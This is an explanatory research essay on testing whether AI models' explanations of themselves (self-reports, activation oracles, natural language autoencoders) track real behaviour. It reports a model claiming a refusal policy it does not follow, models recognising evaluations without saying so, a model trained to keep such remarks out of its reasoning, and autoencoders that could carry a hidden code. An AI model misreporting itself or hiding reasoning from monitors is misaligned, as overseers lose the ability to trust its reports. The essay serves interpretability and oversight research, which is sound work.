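# Consistency and Generalisation as Tests of Whether AI Models' Explanations of Themselves Are Grounded in Behaviour

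## How models are made to explain themselves, and what "grounded" means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People can ask such a model about itself, including which requests it would refuse, why it chose one answer over another, and whether it takes the current conversation to be a test. Researchers have also built tools that translate the numbers inside a model directly into sentences. Both approaches are examples of a *verbalization method*, which is any procedure that produces natural-language statements about a model's behaviour or internal state. These statements usually read well, and can do so even when they are wrong.

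In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, how it would handle requests that encourage discrimination. The model said it would not respond to requests that invoke or exemplify stereotypes or discrimination. But when a user instructed it to write an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers, it complied.

Nothing in ordinary training prevents this. Developers mostly score a model's responses one at a time. The question about discrimination is what Pres and colleagues call a meta-level question, since it asks how the model behaves on a whole class of inputs, while the instruction about non-western thinkers is an object-level input, one member of that class. A model can learn to give a good-sounding answer to the meta-level question, and learn separately to be helpful with instructions, without any step in the training that sets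 the two outputs side by side. (Their own remedy is to do exactly that, and to reward the model when the outputs agree.)

The problem is urgent now because the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, until recently the easiest place to look for its motives, is becoming a less reliable guide to them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects the trend to continue as models grow more intelligent.

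### From numbers to sentences

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand long. Each of these lists is called an *activation*. The next layer takes these activations as input and adds to them, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token.

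An activation can therefore hold things that appear nowhere in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, they found signs that the activation already represented "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. A person who looks at the activation sees only a list of numbers, so researchers are interested in methods that put its contents into words.

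**Self-report.** A *self-report* is the model's own answer, in ordinary text, to a question about itself. This method takes the fewest resources and doesn't examine or change the model's activations. Without special training, the answer may come from anything the model learned earlier, including what people have written about AI models and what the developer taught it about its own policies. The Llama model's statement about discrimination is a self-report of this kind.

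Researchers can also train a model to report on itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a model on a prompt, such as a request to continue the number sequence 1, 4, 6, and recorded the output. From the output they computed a simple property, such as whether the number was even, what the second character was, or whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking of two options. Then they fine-tuned the same model, continuing its training on a small specialised set of examples. Each example described the prompt as a hypothetical ("Suppose you were asked the following"), asked about the property, and gave the recorded property as the right answer. They used 30,000 examples and did not let the model write out any reasoning before it answered.

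Binder and colleagues ask for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and simply respond to the prompt inside it, which takes no self-knowledge. Giving a property requires one more step. They suggest that the model might take this step by self-simulation, computing internally what it would have answered and then reading off the property, such as the second character, but they leave the mechanism open. Training rewards the right label however the model arrives at it, including by guessing. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time, so they count a model as successful only if it does better than always giving the most common answer.

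**Activation oracles.** An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study, the target. They run the target on some text and save the activations from one layer. Then they write a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of that layer, a row of placeholder tokens (they use question marks), one for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes this prompt, they add the saved activations to its own internal vectors at the placeholders, just after its second layer:

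h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the target, h is the vector the oracle computed for the placeholder, and the double bars stand for length. Dividing v by its own length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h, so activations from different layers are all added at the same strength. The formula adds the rescaled v to h rather than replacing h, so some trace of the placeholder question mark remains, which is a possible source of error.

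The oracle learns from about a million question-and-answer pairs of three kinds. Some concern system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. For example, the target might be instructed to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. For the rest, which need no human labels, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

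In every pair, the right answer comes from something the researchers already know about the text or its setting, and the oracle is rewarded for matching it. As a result, the oracle never learns to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers when its confidence is low. Because the oracle is itself a capable language model, it may also recover the gist of the original text from an activation and then draw its own conclusion, for example that the user is probably Irish, when the target never made that inference.

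**Natural language autoencoders.** Here there is no question and no answer key. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, which usually runs to a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and has to produce the activation again. Its attempt is AR(z). Both begin as copies of the target, except that the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to make this quantity small:

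L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared length of the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The idea is that if the text alone is enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain the information the activation contained.

A loss is hard to judge on its own, so they convert it into the *fraction of variance explained*:

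FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. To take invented numbers, suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and that the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15. The fraction is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The finished NLAs in the paper lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

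The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activation from a description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, each description scores −‖h − AR(z)‖², and the update makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

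This does not work on its own, because a fresh copy of the target has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. So the researchers give the pair a warm start. They cut pieces of text off at random points, have another model (Claude Opus 4.5) summarise each piece up to the cut, and take the target's activation at the last token. The verbalizer is trained to turn the activation into the summary, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained is around 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from readable language.

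A private code could satisfy the reconstruction loss just as well as readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. The output looks like an explanation because of the warm start on summaries and the penalty, and it keeps the style of those summaries, short paragraphs under bold topic headings, to the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also find that descriptions tend to get the theme right and the particulars wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may report that the text mentions a certain king of that dynasty when it does not. A plausible reason is that the king's name steers the reconstructor towards the right region, so the false detail does little harm to the reconstruction or even improves it.

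Bai's June 2026 blog post on joint work with six colleagues, *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, compares the three methods by their inputs and by what the training supervises. The table uses the same comparison and adds, for each method, a kind of statement that could score well in training and still mislead a reader about causes.

| Method | What goes in | What training rewards | What could score well and still mislead |
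|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, no special training | A question in ordinary text | Responses that are good one at a time | A respectable policy that the model does not follow |
| Self-report, trained | A question about a hypothetical prompt | A match with the model's recorded behaviour | A correct forecast reached by a rule of thumb |
| Activation oracle | Activations at placeholder tokens, plus a question | A match with a reference answer | A conclusion that the oracle drew and the target did not |
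| NLA | One activation at a time | A close reconstruction of the activation | A false detail that helps the reconstructor |

No row contains a reward for a true account of why the model did what it did, because to give that reward, someone would already have to know the true account. For most behaviour, nobody does.

### Four things a statement can be

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of several things, and the discrimination case, with some invented details, is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a model refuses requests about ethnic groups whenever they contain one of a dozen abusive words, and fulfils them otherwise. Suppose also that the words themselves trigger the refusal, without the model weighing harm.

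When asked about its policy, the model answers, "I refuse any request that encourages discrimination." This answer is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. It is also useless as a guide to what the model will do. When asked for an argument against non-western thinkers, the model writes one, because the request contains none of the dozen words.

A better answer would be "I refuse requests in abusive language, because I judge that their authors mean harm." From this, a reader can tell which requests the model will refuse. The statement is *behaviourally grounded*, meaning that it carries information about what this model does, so it would be false if the model behaved differently. By contrast, "I sometimes refuse harmful requests" is true of nearly every commercial chatbot and so conveys almost nothing about any one of them. But the better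 answer is still wrong about the cause, since the model makes no judgement about authors. A statement is *faithful* when it correctly describes the process that produced the behaviour, which is a stronger requirement than behavioural grounding.

The third answer is, "Certain abusive words set off my refusals, whatever the request is for." This is faithful by the terms of the example, but an outsider with a few thousand of the model's responses could have found the same thing by swapping words in and out of the requests. The answer therefore doesn't show *privileged access*, which is information about a model that it can report and an outside observer with the same data cannot. To test for privileged access, someone could pick a rare word absent from all the records and ask the model whether that word would make it refuse. The model would show privileged access if it answered correctly where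 a well-informed outsider could only guess.

The four do not build on one another in a fixed order. A model that correctly predicts its response to the rare word has privileged access to a fact about its behaviour, but has given no account of causes, faithful or otherwise. An explanation can also be grounded without being plausible. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that reports refusing a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". A reader might well doubt that any developer had shipped such a silly policy, but if the report is accurate, an auditor can use it to see exactly where the model refuses too much or too little.

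Binder and colleagues test for privileged access experimentally. They define a model as having introspective access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" fails the test even when GPT-4o says it, because the developer probably put the sentence into the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not pass, because a model that had received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication might have inferred this from the feedback, as anyone else could. In practice, they train one model on records of its own behaviour, train a second model on the same records, and compare how well the two predict the first model's behaviour on questions new to both.

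Psychologists arrived at much the same standard for people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and virtually all denied its influence when asked directly, though Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have done so to avoid looking foolish. In a different experiment, people read about a job applicant and reported what had influenced their judgement of her intelligence. Their reports were very accurate, with a correlation of .94 with the true effects, but the guesses of people who had seen only a summary of the relevant factors had a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what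 influences people, and that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Other psychologists have disputed how widely their results apply, but the need for comparison with an observer is hard to dispute and applies equally to machines.

### Consistency and generalisation

Nobody can look up the true explanation, so researchers test for properties that a true explanation should have. *Consistency* covers four of them. A story-writing task that Bai describes can illustrate these. A model is about to write a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and someone wants to know beforehand whether the lighthouse will be old.

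*Consistency with itself* means that a method gives compatible answers when someone samples it again, rewords the question or applies it at a nearby position. Self-reports are inconsistent if, for the same model and prompt, one predicts an old lighthouse and another predicts a new one. An NLA is inconsistent if it describes a crumbling tower at one token and a gleaming tower at the next.

*Consistency across tasks* means that a method that works on one kind of question also works on another. The most important distinction is between prediction and explanation. Bai counts questions about a property of the coming output, such as the age of the lighthouse, as prediction. Bai counts questions about what the model currently represents about its input as explanation, such as whether it represents the prompt as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a method gave real access to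 the model's workings, it should be of some use for both.

*Agreement between methods* compares the answers that different verbalization methods give to the same question about the same model. If a self-report predicts an old lighthouse and the activation oracle predicts a new one, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. It is harder to score a method that gives no answer. This can happen with an NLA, which receives no question and may not mention the lighthouse's age in its description.

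Another form of consistency is *match with behaviour*, which means that the model, when run, does what its statement implies. This is the only form that compares the statement with something other than more statements. In the lighthouse example, checking it means letting the model write the story and reading the result. Binder and colleagues check every forecast in a similar way, using a separate conversation with sampling randomness switched off so that there is a single output to compare.

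*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered input. The observer may be a person, another model or a piece of code. If a model explains that it refused a request because of one abusive word, an observer should expect it to comply once the word is gone, and a researcher can delete the word and check. Pres and colleagues similarly hold that an explanation is valuable to the extent that it lets an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs.

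In some experiments, researchers know part of the correct explanation beforehand. In a *hint setting*, they add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and check whether the model says the cue influenced it. They run the prompt with and without the cue to learn whether it changed the model's answer. In a *planted behaviour* experiment, they train a behaviour into the model, so they know what a correct explanation would be. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, tested their oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever stating it. An oracle was correct if it named the word.

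*Generalisation* is accuracy that holds on inputs, tasks, formats or models not used to train or tune the method. Choosing the wording of a question counts as tuning. For the secret-word test and two similar ones, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question to the oracle and reported results for the version that did better on a separate set of validation prompts. This tuning was slight and they disclose it, but the question was still fitted to the task, even though the oracle was not.

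How much we can conclude from a result depends on how far the test is from the training. In the closest tests, the model answers the same question about new examples. Pres and colleagues trained on 756 requests from eight categories and held back 84 others from those same categories. They also held back two whole categories, which is a harder test. Binder and colleagues went about as far. For example, their models learned to predict the second character of their own completions of Wikipedia sentences, then had to predict the same property, which they had already practised, when continuing a list of animals.

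The next kind of generalisation is to new formats, where the content stays the same but the wording or the form of the answer changes. For another test of their oracles, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food or board game. The models answered open questions about these people correctly over 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell to near chance when the questions were rewritten as yes-or-no questions. If a model's knowledge of simple facts can depend this much on the form of the question, its knowledge of itself may too.

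New tasks require a different kind of answer. For example, an oracle trained on sentiment, system prompts and missing stretches of text must name a secret word that appears nowhere in the text that produced the activations it was given. New models are the hardest test of generalisation. Karvonen's team trained each oracle on an original model's activations, then applied it without further training to copies of that model that had since been fine-tuned to hide something. These copies are still closely related to the original. A model with a different architecture, whose activations may not even have the same number of entries, would be a much harder test.

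## What consistency and generalisation can prove in principle

The argument for testing consistency and generalisation is that a grounded method tracks a fact about the model, such as whether it will refuse a certain request. That fact doesn't depend on the wording of the question or the method used to answer it. So a grounded method should give the same answer when someone rewords the question, agree with other grounded methods, and keep working in new settings. Bai relies on a version of this argument in expecting any two methods that tap the same mechanism to agree.

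Researchers can test the premise about wording by holding the fact fixed themselves. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on the activations of three open models and asked them for reports about emotion-like states. Konrad kept the intervention the same while varying the example answers in the prompt. Examples from the wrong source shifted the reports towards that source's answers, which counts against the reports. Konrad argues that benchmarks should include this kind of check before anyone treats accuracy as evidence of self-knowledge.

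If the argument holds, a method that fails such tests is ungrounded, or grounded only over a narrower range than its users assumed. It does not follow that a method must be grounded if it passes.

### Disagreement sets a minimum error

Suppose two methods answer the same questions, each of which has exactly one correct answer, and their answers differ on a share d of the questions. Wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of questions that each method gets wrong, then

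e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

The two methods' error rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more.

If d is 40% over 100 questions, the two methods disagree on 40 of them. They therefore make at least 40 errors between them, so at least one method makes 20 or more. The errors might be split evenly, or one method might be perfect and the other wrong 40 times. Similarly, if a single method answers every question twice and 40% of its answers change, its average error rate over the two rounds is at least 20%. Calculating these bounds doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which is a large part of the appeal of consistency tests.

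There is no matching upper limit. For yes-or-no questions, exactly one method is wrong wherever the two differ, so

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

where s is the share of questions on which the methods agree and are both wrong. Comparing the answers reveals d but not s. If the methods agree perfectly, d is zero and each has an error rate of s, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Agreement can still be good evidence if the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose two methods are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions. They agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the wrong answer 9% of the time, so about 16% of their shared answers are wrong. If each question instead has ten possible answers, and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, that figure falls to 2%. But there is little reason to expect verbalization methods to be independent. A self-report comes from the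 target model itself, and activation oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of it. If the target absorbed a false idea about language models from its training data, all three may repeat it.

Comparing answers with behaviour is a stronger test, because what the model does is the correct answer to a question about what it will do. This makes e₂ zero in the formula, so the rate of disagreement is the method's error rate. A close match therefore shows that the error rate is low, but only for the kind of question tested, and it does not show why the model behaved as it did.

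### Ways to pass without being grounded

Researchers once made a similar bet about truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed finding what a model takes to be true by looking for something in its activations that behaves consistently, as truth does. The method pairs each question with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and the answer "no" (x⁻), and trains a small classifier to give each version a probability p of being true. If one version is true the other is false, so the training penalises

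[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

and a further term discourages the classifier from answering 50% every time. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly. Take whether a question has an even number of words. A classifier could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. The penalty is zero in both cases, and the classifier has learned nothing about truth.

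Explanations can also pass consistency tests without depending on the model's behaviour. A reporter that answers every question about misconduct with "I never do that" gives the same answer however often someone samples it, and its answers carry over to kinds of misconduct that nobody had asked about before. They even match behaviour well if misconduct is rare. If a model deceives its users in 2% of conversations, the reporter is right about the other 98%. Reversing the question would catch a reporter that always answers "no", since it would have to deny being honest as well as being deceptive, but it would not catch one that always denies wrongdoing.

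A good description of AI assistants in general is harder to detect. If it is right about a typical model on 90 of 100 questions, it will be right about the next typical model on roughly 90 as well, so it passes even the test of transfer to new models. But the score measures how typical the models are. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were in a similar position when they judged the job applicant, since common theories about people worked as well for them as self-knowledge would have. The description becomes useless when a model behaves unusually, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

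The remaining case involves two models that share a code. Take a working NLA and swap the words "refuse" and "comply" in everything the verbalizer writes, then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. The reconstructor rebuilds every activation exactly as well as before, while a human reader learns the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and σ any reversible rewriting of texts. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

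(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. The rewriting cancels out, so every score based on the round trip stays the same, whatever σ does to the meaning for a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence on how close real NLAs come to this. They report that in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. In their finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a code at the level of meaning, because a paraphrase of a false claim makes the same false claim.

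Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a code deliberately. They gave an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on false statements about each text, then trained it normally. Its fraction of variance explained reached 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. They suggest that a few true details might have been enough for the reconstructor. Even the false warm-start texts nearly always quoted the final words of the passage correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token still reached 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to read, which would be a shared code.

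### What an explanation adds

Raw accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits to a prompt and uses a model's explanation to predict which edits will change its answer. If 80 of them leave the answer unchanged, an explanation that implies no edit will change it scores 80% without identifying any of the 20 that do.

A better measure is how much an explanation improves on a baseline. Let b be the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation, and a the accuracy with it. The gain is a − b. Since the baseline leaves errors on a share 1 − b of the items, and the explanation can remove at most all of these, the share of removable errors that it does remove is

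g = (a − b) / (1 − b)

With a baseline of 80%, an explanation that raises accuracy to 85% removes a quarter of the remaining errors, a gain of 25%. One that leaves accuracy at 80% has a gain of zero, and one that lowers it to 70% has a gain of −50%. The fraction of variance explained has the same form, with the average activation as its baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the simple difference in accuracy between predictions of a model's answers made with and without its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a normalised measure.

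Accuracy can still fail to reflect useful information when one answer is much more common. An explanation that correctly picks out 10 of the 20 edits that matter, but wrongly picks out 10 of the 80 that don't, also scores 80%, the same as "nothing matters". If we instead score the two groups of edits separately and average the results, "nothing matters" scores 50% and the more informative explanation scores about 69%.

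The baseline also has to address the specific doubt being tested. If a reader might have worked out the answer from the conversation alone, the baseline should be a reader who sees the conversation but not the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made this comparison with five models as readers. Explanations from the original models gave no improvement over the baseline. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, so whether an explanation helps can depend on the reader.

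A test of whether an explanation is generic should use an explanation of something else as its baseline. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compare the description of one text with the description of a closely related one, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If the first text's description mentions only that a book was lent, it is no better than the other text's description for answering who lent it. The same comparison works for self-descriptions. A model's self-description adds nothing if an observer predicts the model's behaviour just as well from another model's self-description.

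### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can reconstruct an activation well without explaining it, even when the description is in ordinary English with no hidden code. Their example is a description with two parts. One part lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". This list identifies which activation to rebuild, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The other part is a claim about what the activation does, namely that it reflects a decision by the model to soften bad news. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activation.

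Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not played the role they proposed, the model would not have given that answer. Šekrst and Geld connect this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a belief is sensitive if the person would stop holding it in the case where it was false. A reader who believes the claim about softening bad news because of a high reconstruction score has an insensitive belief, since a false claim might have scored just as well.

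The available evidence partly supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from NLA descriptions and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This looks like some pressure towards truth. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's own processing.

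Denamganaï measured a related gap, reporting results as gains over scores obtained with shuffled evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, methods that used the NLA gained 58 to 74% at picking out which conversation an account described. A model reading the NLA's description gained only 12% when it had to tell a true account of one conversation from fluent, slightly altered versions. The same model gained at least 92% on this task when given the conversation itself. The description therefore lacked most of the detail needed to reject a false account.

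The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly calls it horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average out to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected error as before, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

The NLA paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contains a substantial reply. They edited descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. Changing a planned rhyme in the description could change the rhyme the model wrote, and replacing "reward" with "penalty" shifted its choice between odd and even numbers. The second result is more persuasive because the edit did not swap "odd" and "even" themselves. The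 success of these edits would be hard to explain if the descriptions had no connection with what the activations do.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but think the edit shows only that the words pick out a state that influences the output. That state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the model might respond to the edit the same way in each case. They also point out that the evidence came from the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score.

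They are right about the score, but they go too far in concluding that it is completely insensitive to claims about an activation's role, since they concede that such claims can change the reconstruction. Denamganaï likewise notes that the proof about rewritten texts allows trained NLAs to have both good reconstruction and trustworthy descriptions. Šekrst and Geld propose a sensible experiment to test whether they do, in which researchers edit the claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

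### When inconsistency is innocent

Disagreement between two methods implies a minimum error only if both address the same question and that question has one correct answer. Bai offers two explanations of disagreement that involve no error. The methods may describe different parts of the same computation, since each receives a different input, or they may detect different mechanisms behind the same behaviour. For example, a model could have two separate triggers for refusing a request, and each method might identify a different one. Bai's third explanation is that some of the statements are only weakly grounded. Disagreement alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a narrower question can help, such as whether a particular edit would end the refusal.

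Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that when someone asks a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, it can combine clues from the whole conversation that it had not put together while responding. Its answer could then differ from an accurate description of an earlier activation. Similarly, a method may read one layer correctly but fail to generalise to another because the model stores the information differently there.

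Behaviour itself varies when a model samples its responses at random. If it refuses a request with probability p, two independent responses differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At a refusal rate of 70%, they differ 42% of the time, slightly more than the disagreement in the earlier example, without any error. Researchers can account for this by measuring rates. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) samples ten responses before and after each edit to a prompt and counts how many show the behaviour. At a refusal rate of 70%, two batches of ten from an unchanged prompt will still often differ by two or more refusals, so one part of its data consists of edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 10. Researchers can also ask a model to report the rate directly, as Pres and colleagues did for simulated biased coins. That question has a single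 correct answer, so two reports that clearly differ cannot both be right.

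## Comparing several methods on the same questions

Putting the same questions to several verbalization methods is the most direct way to find out whether they agree. Bai, Hua, Wang, Xu, Lee, Pavlick and Tan did this with self-report, activation oracles and an NLA on three small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The explanation question was whether the model takes its current input to be a test, and the prediction question was about a story the model had not yet written. They report that no method was consistent across tasks, either with itself or with the others. They published the work as a blog post in June and describe it as ongoing. No paper had followed by early December 2026.

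### Is this an evaluation?

For the explanation task, the team took 200 prompts from each of three evaluation datasets: a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning problems; and StrongREJECT, which contains harmful requests that a model should refuse.

The self-reporting model and the oracle each answered two multiple-choice questions. The first asked how likely it was that the interaction was an evaluation, on a five-step scale, and the team counted the top two steps (60% and above) as detection. The second asked for the best description of the interaction. The team counted "benchmarking or evaluation setup" and "research experiment studying model behavior" as detection, but not "ordinary user interaction", "creative writing task" or "unclear". An NLA doesn't take questions as input, so a judge model read its descriptions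 and decided whether they showed awareness of an evaluation.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, self-report flagged the most evaluations on all three datasets, while the oracle and the NLA flagged fewer than 5%. On the other two models, the team compared only self-report and the oracle. The oracle flagged more prompts than self-report on Qwen 3 8B and fewer on Gemma 2 9B.

The low NLA figure contrasts with results on Claude. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that NLA descriptions indicated an evaluation on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The two reasons Bai offers for the difference are that Qwen 2.5 7B is a much smaller model and that the Claude study compared the NLA with the model's written reasoning, which is easier to beat than its answer to a direct question.

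A more serious problem is that Bai's study, unlike the Claude study, included no ordinary conversations. A method that always answered "evaluation" would have flagged all 600 prompts and come first. Self-report's lead on Qwen 2.5 7B may therefore reflect real recognition, or only a tendency to say yes when someone suggests the idea. The same doubt applies to the reversal between Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. If the team added 600 ordinary conversations and averaged the scores on the two sets, a method that always answered "evaluation" would score 50%.

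Using ordinary conversations would not be enough alone, because we cannot tell from a prompt's source how the model interpreted it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) measured how often a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. They counted suspicions about the purpose of a request separately from remarks that the input looked like a test question. They then trained a copy of the model to write § in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to keep such remarks out of its reasoning. The table gives their results for two of the datasets that Bai used and for WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

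| Dataset | Original model suspects the purpose is evaluation | Original model notes a test question | Trained copy writes § |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.5% | 44.5% | 63.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 7.5% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| WildChat | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% |

The original model expressed suspicion about purpose more often in real conversations than on either benchmark. The trained copy wrote § on only 2.6% of StrongREJECT prompts, but on 93.9% of them when its system prompt said it was under evaluation. It could therefore produce the sign on these prompts, but mostly did not treat them as a test. The copy responds mainly to exam-like formats, so § probably misses some suspicion about purpose. If Qwen 2.5 7B is similar, a method that flags under 5% of StrongREJECT prompts could be more accurate than one that flags most of them.

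Small models may recognise evaluations even less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in 94.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses to prompts from an honesty benchmark. But what a model says unprompted can differ greatly from what it says when asked. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked after the interaction, but mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%. The self-reports in Bai's study are answers to a direct question and NLA descriptions are not, so some gap between their rates would be unsurprising even if both methods worked perfectly.

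### An oracle that described its own prompt

Bai's team also looked at the reasons the oracle gave for its answers. In one case, the oracle wrote that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". The target's conversation did not mention a layer, but the oracle's own prompt contains a layer number and the row of question marks.

The placeholder can have this effect because its vector h makes up as much of the sum h′ as the rescaled activation does. If the two are perpendicular, the squared length of the sum is

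‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h‖² = 2‖h‖²

and half of it comes from the question mark. Training can teach an oracle to disregard that half on familiar questions, but Bai suggests that it may leak into the answer when the task is outside the training domain, or when the placeholder happens to be relevant. A question about whether something is a test has both problems, since a layer number and a row of symbols do look like part of an experiment.

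Replacing the placeholder's vector would not fully solve the problem, because the oracle can still read the layer number as ordinary text. A better check is to keep the prompt and insert activations from an unrelated conversation. If the oracle still answers "likely an evaluation", the answer did not come from the target. In Bai's design this error would raise the oracle's score, because every prompt was an evaluation and any reason for saying so earned credit.

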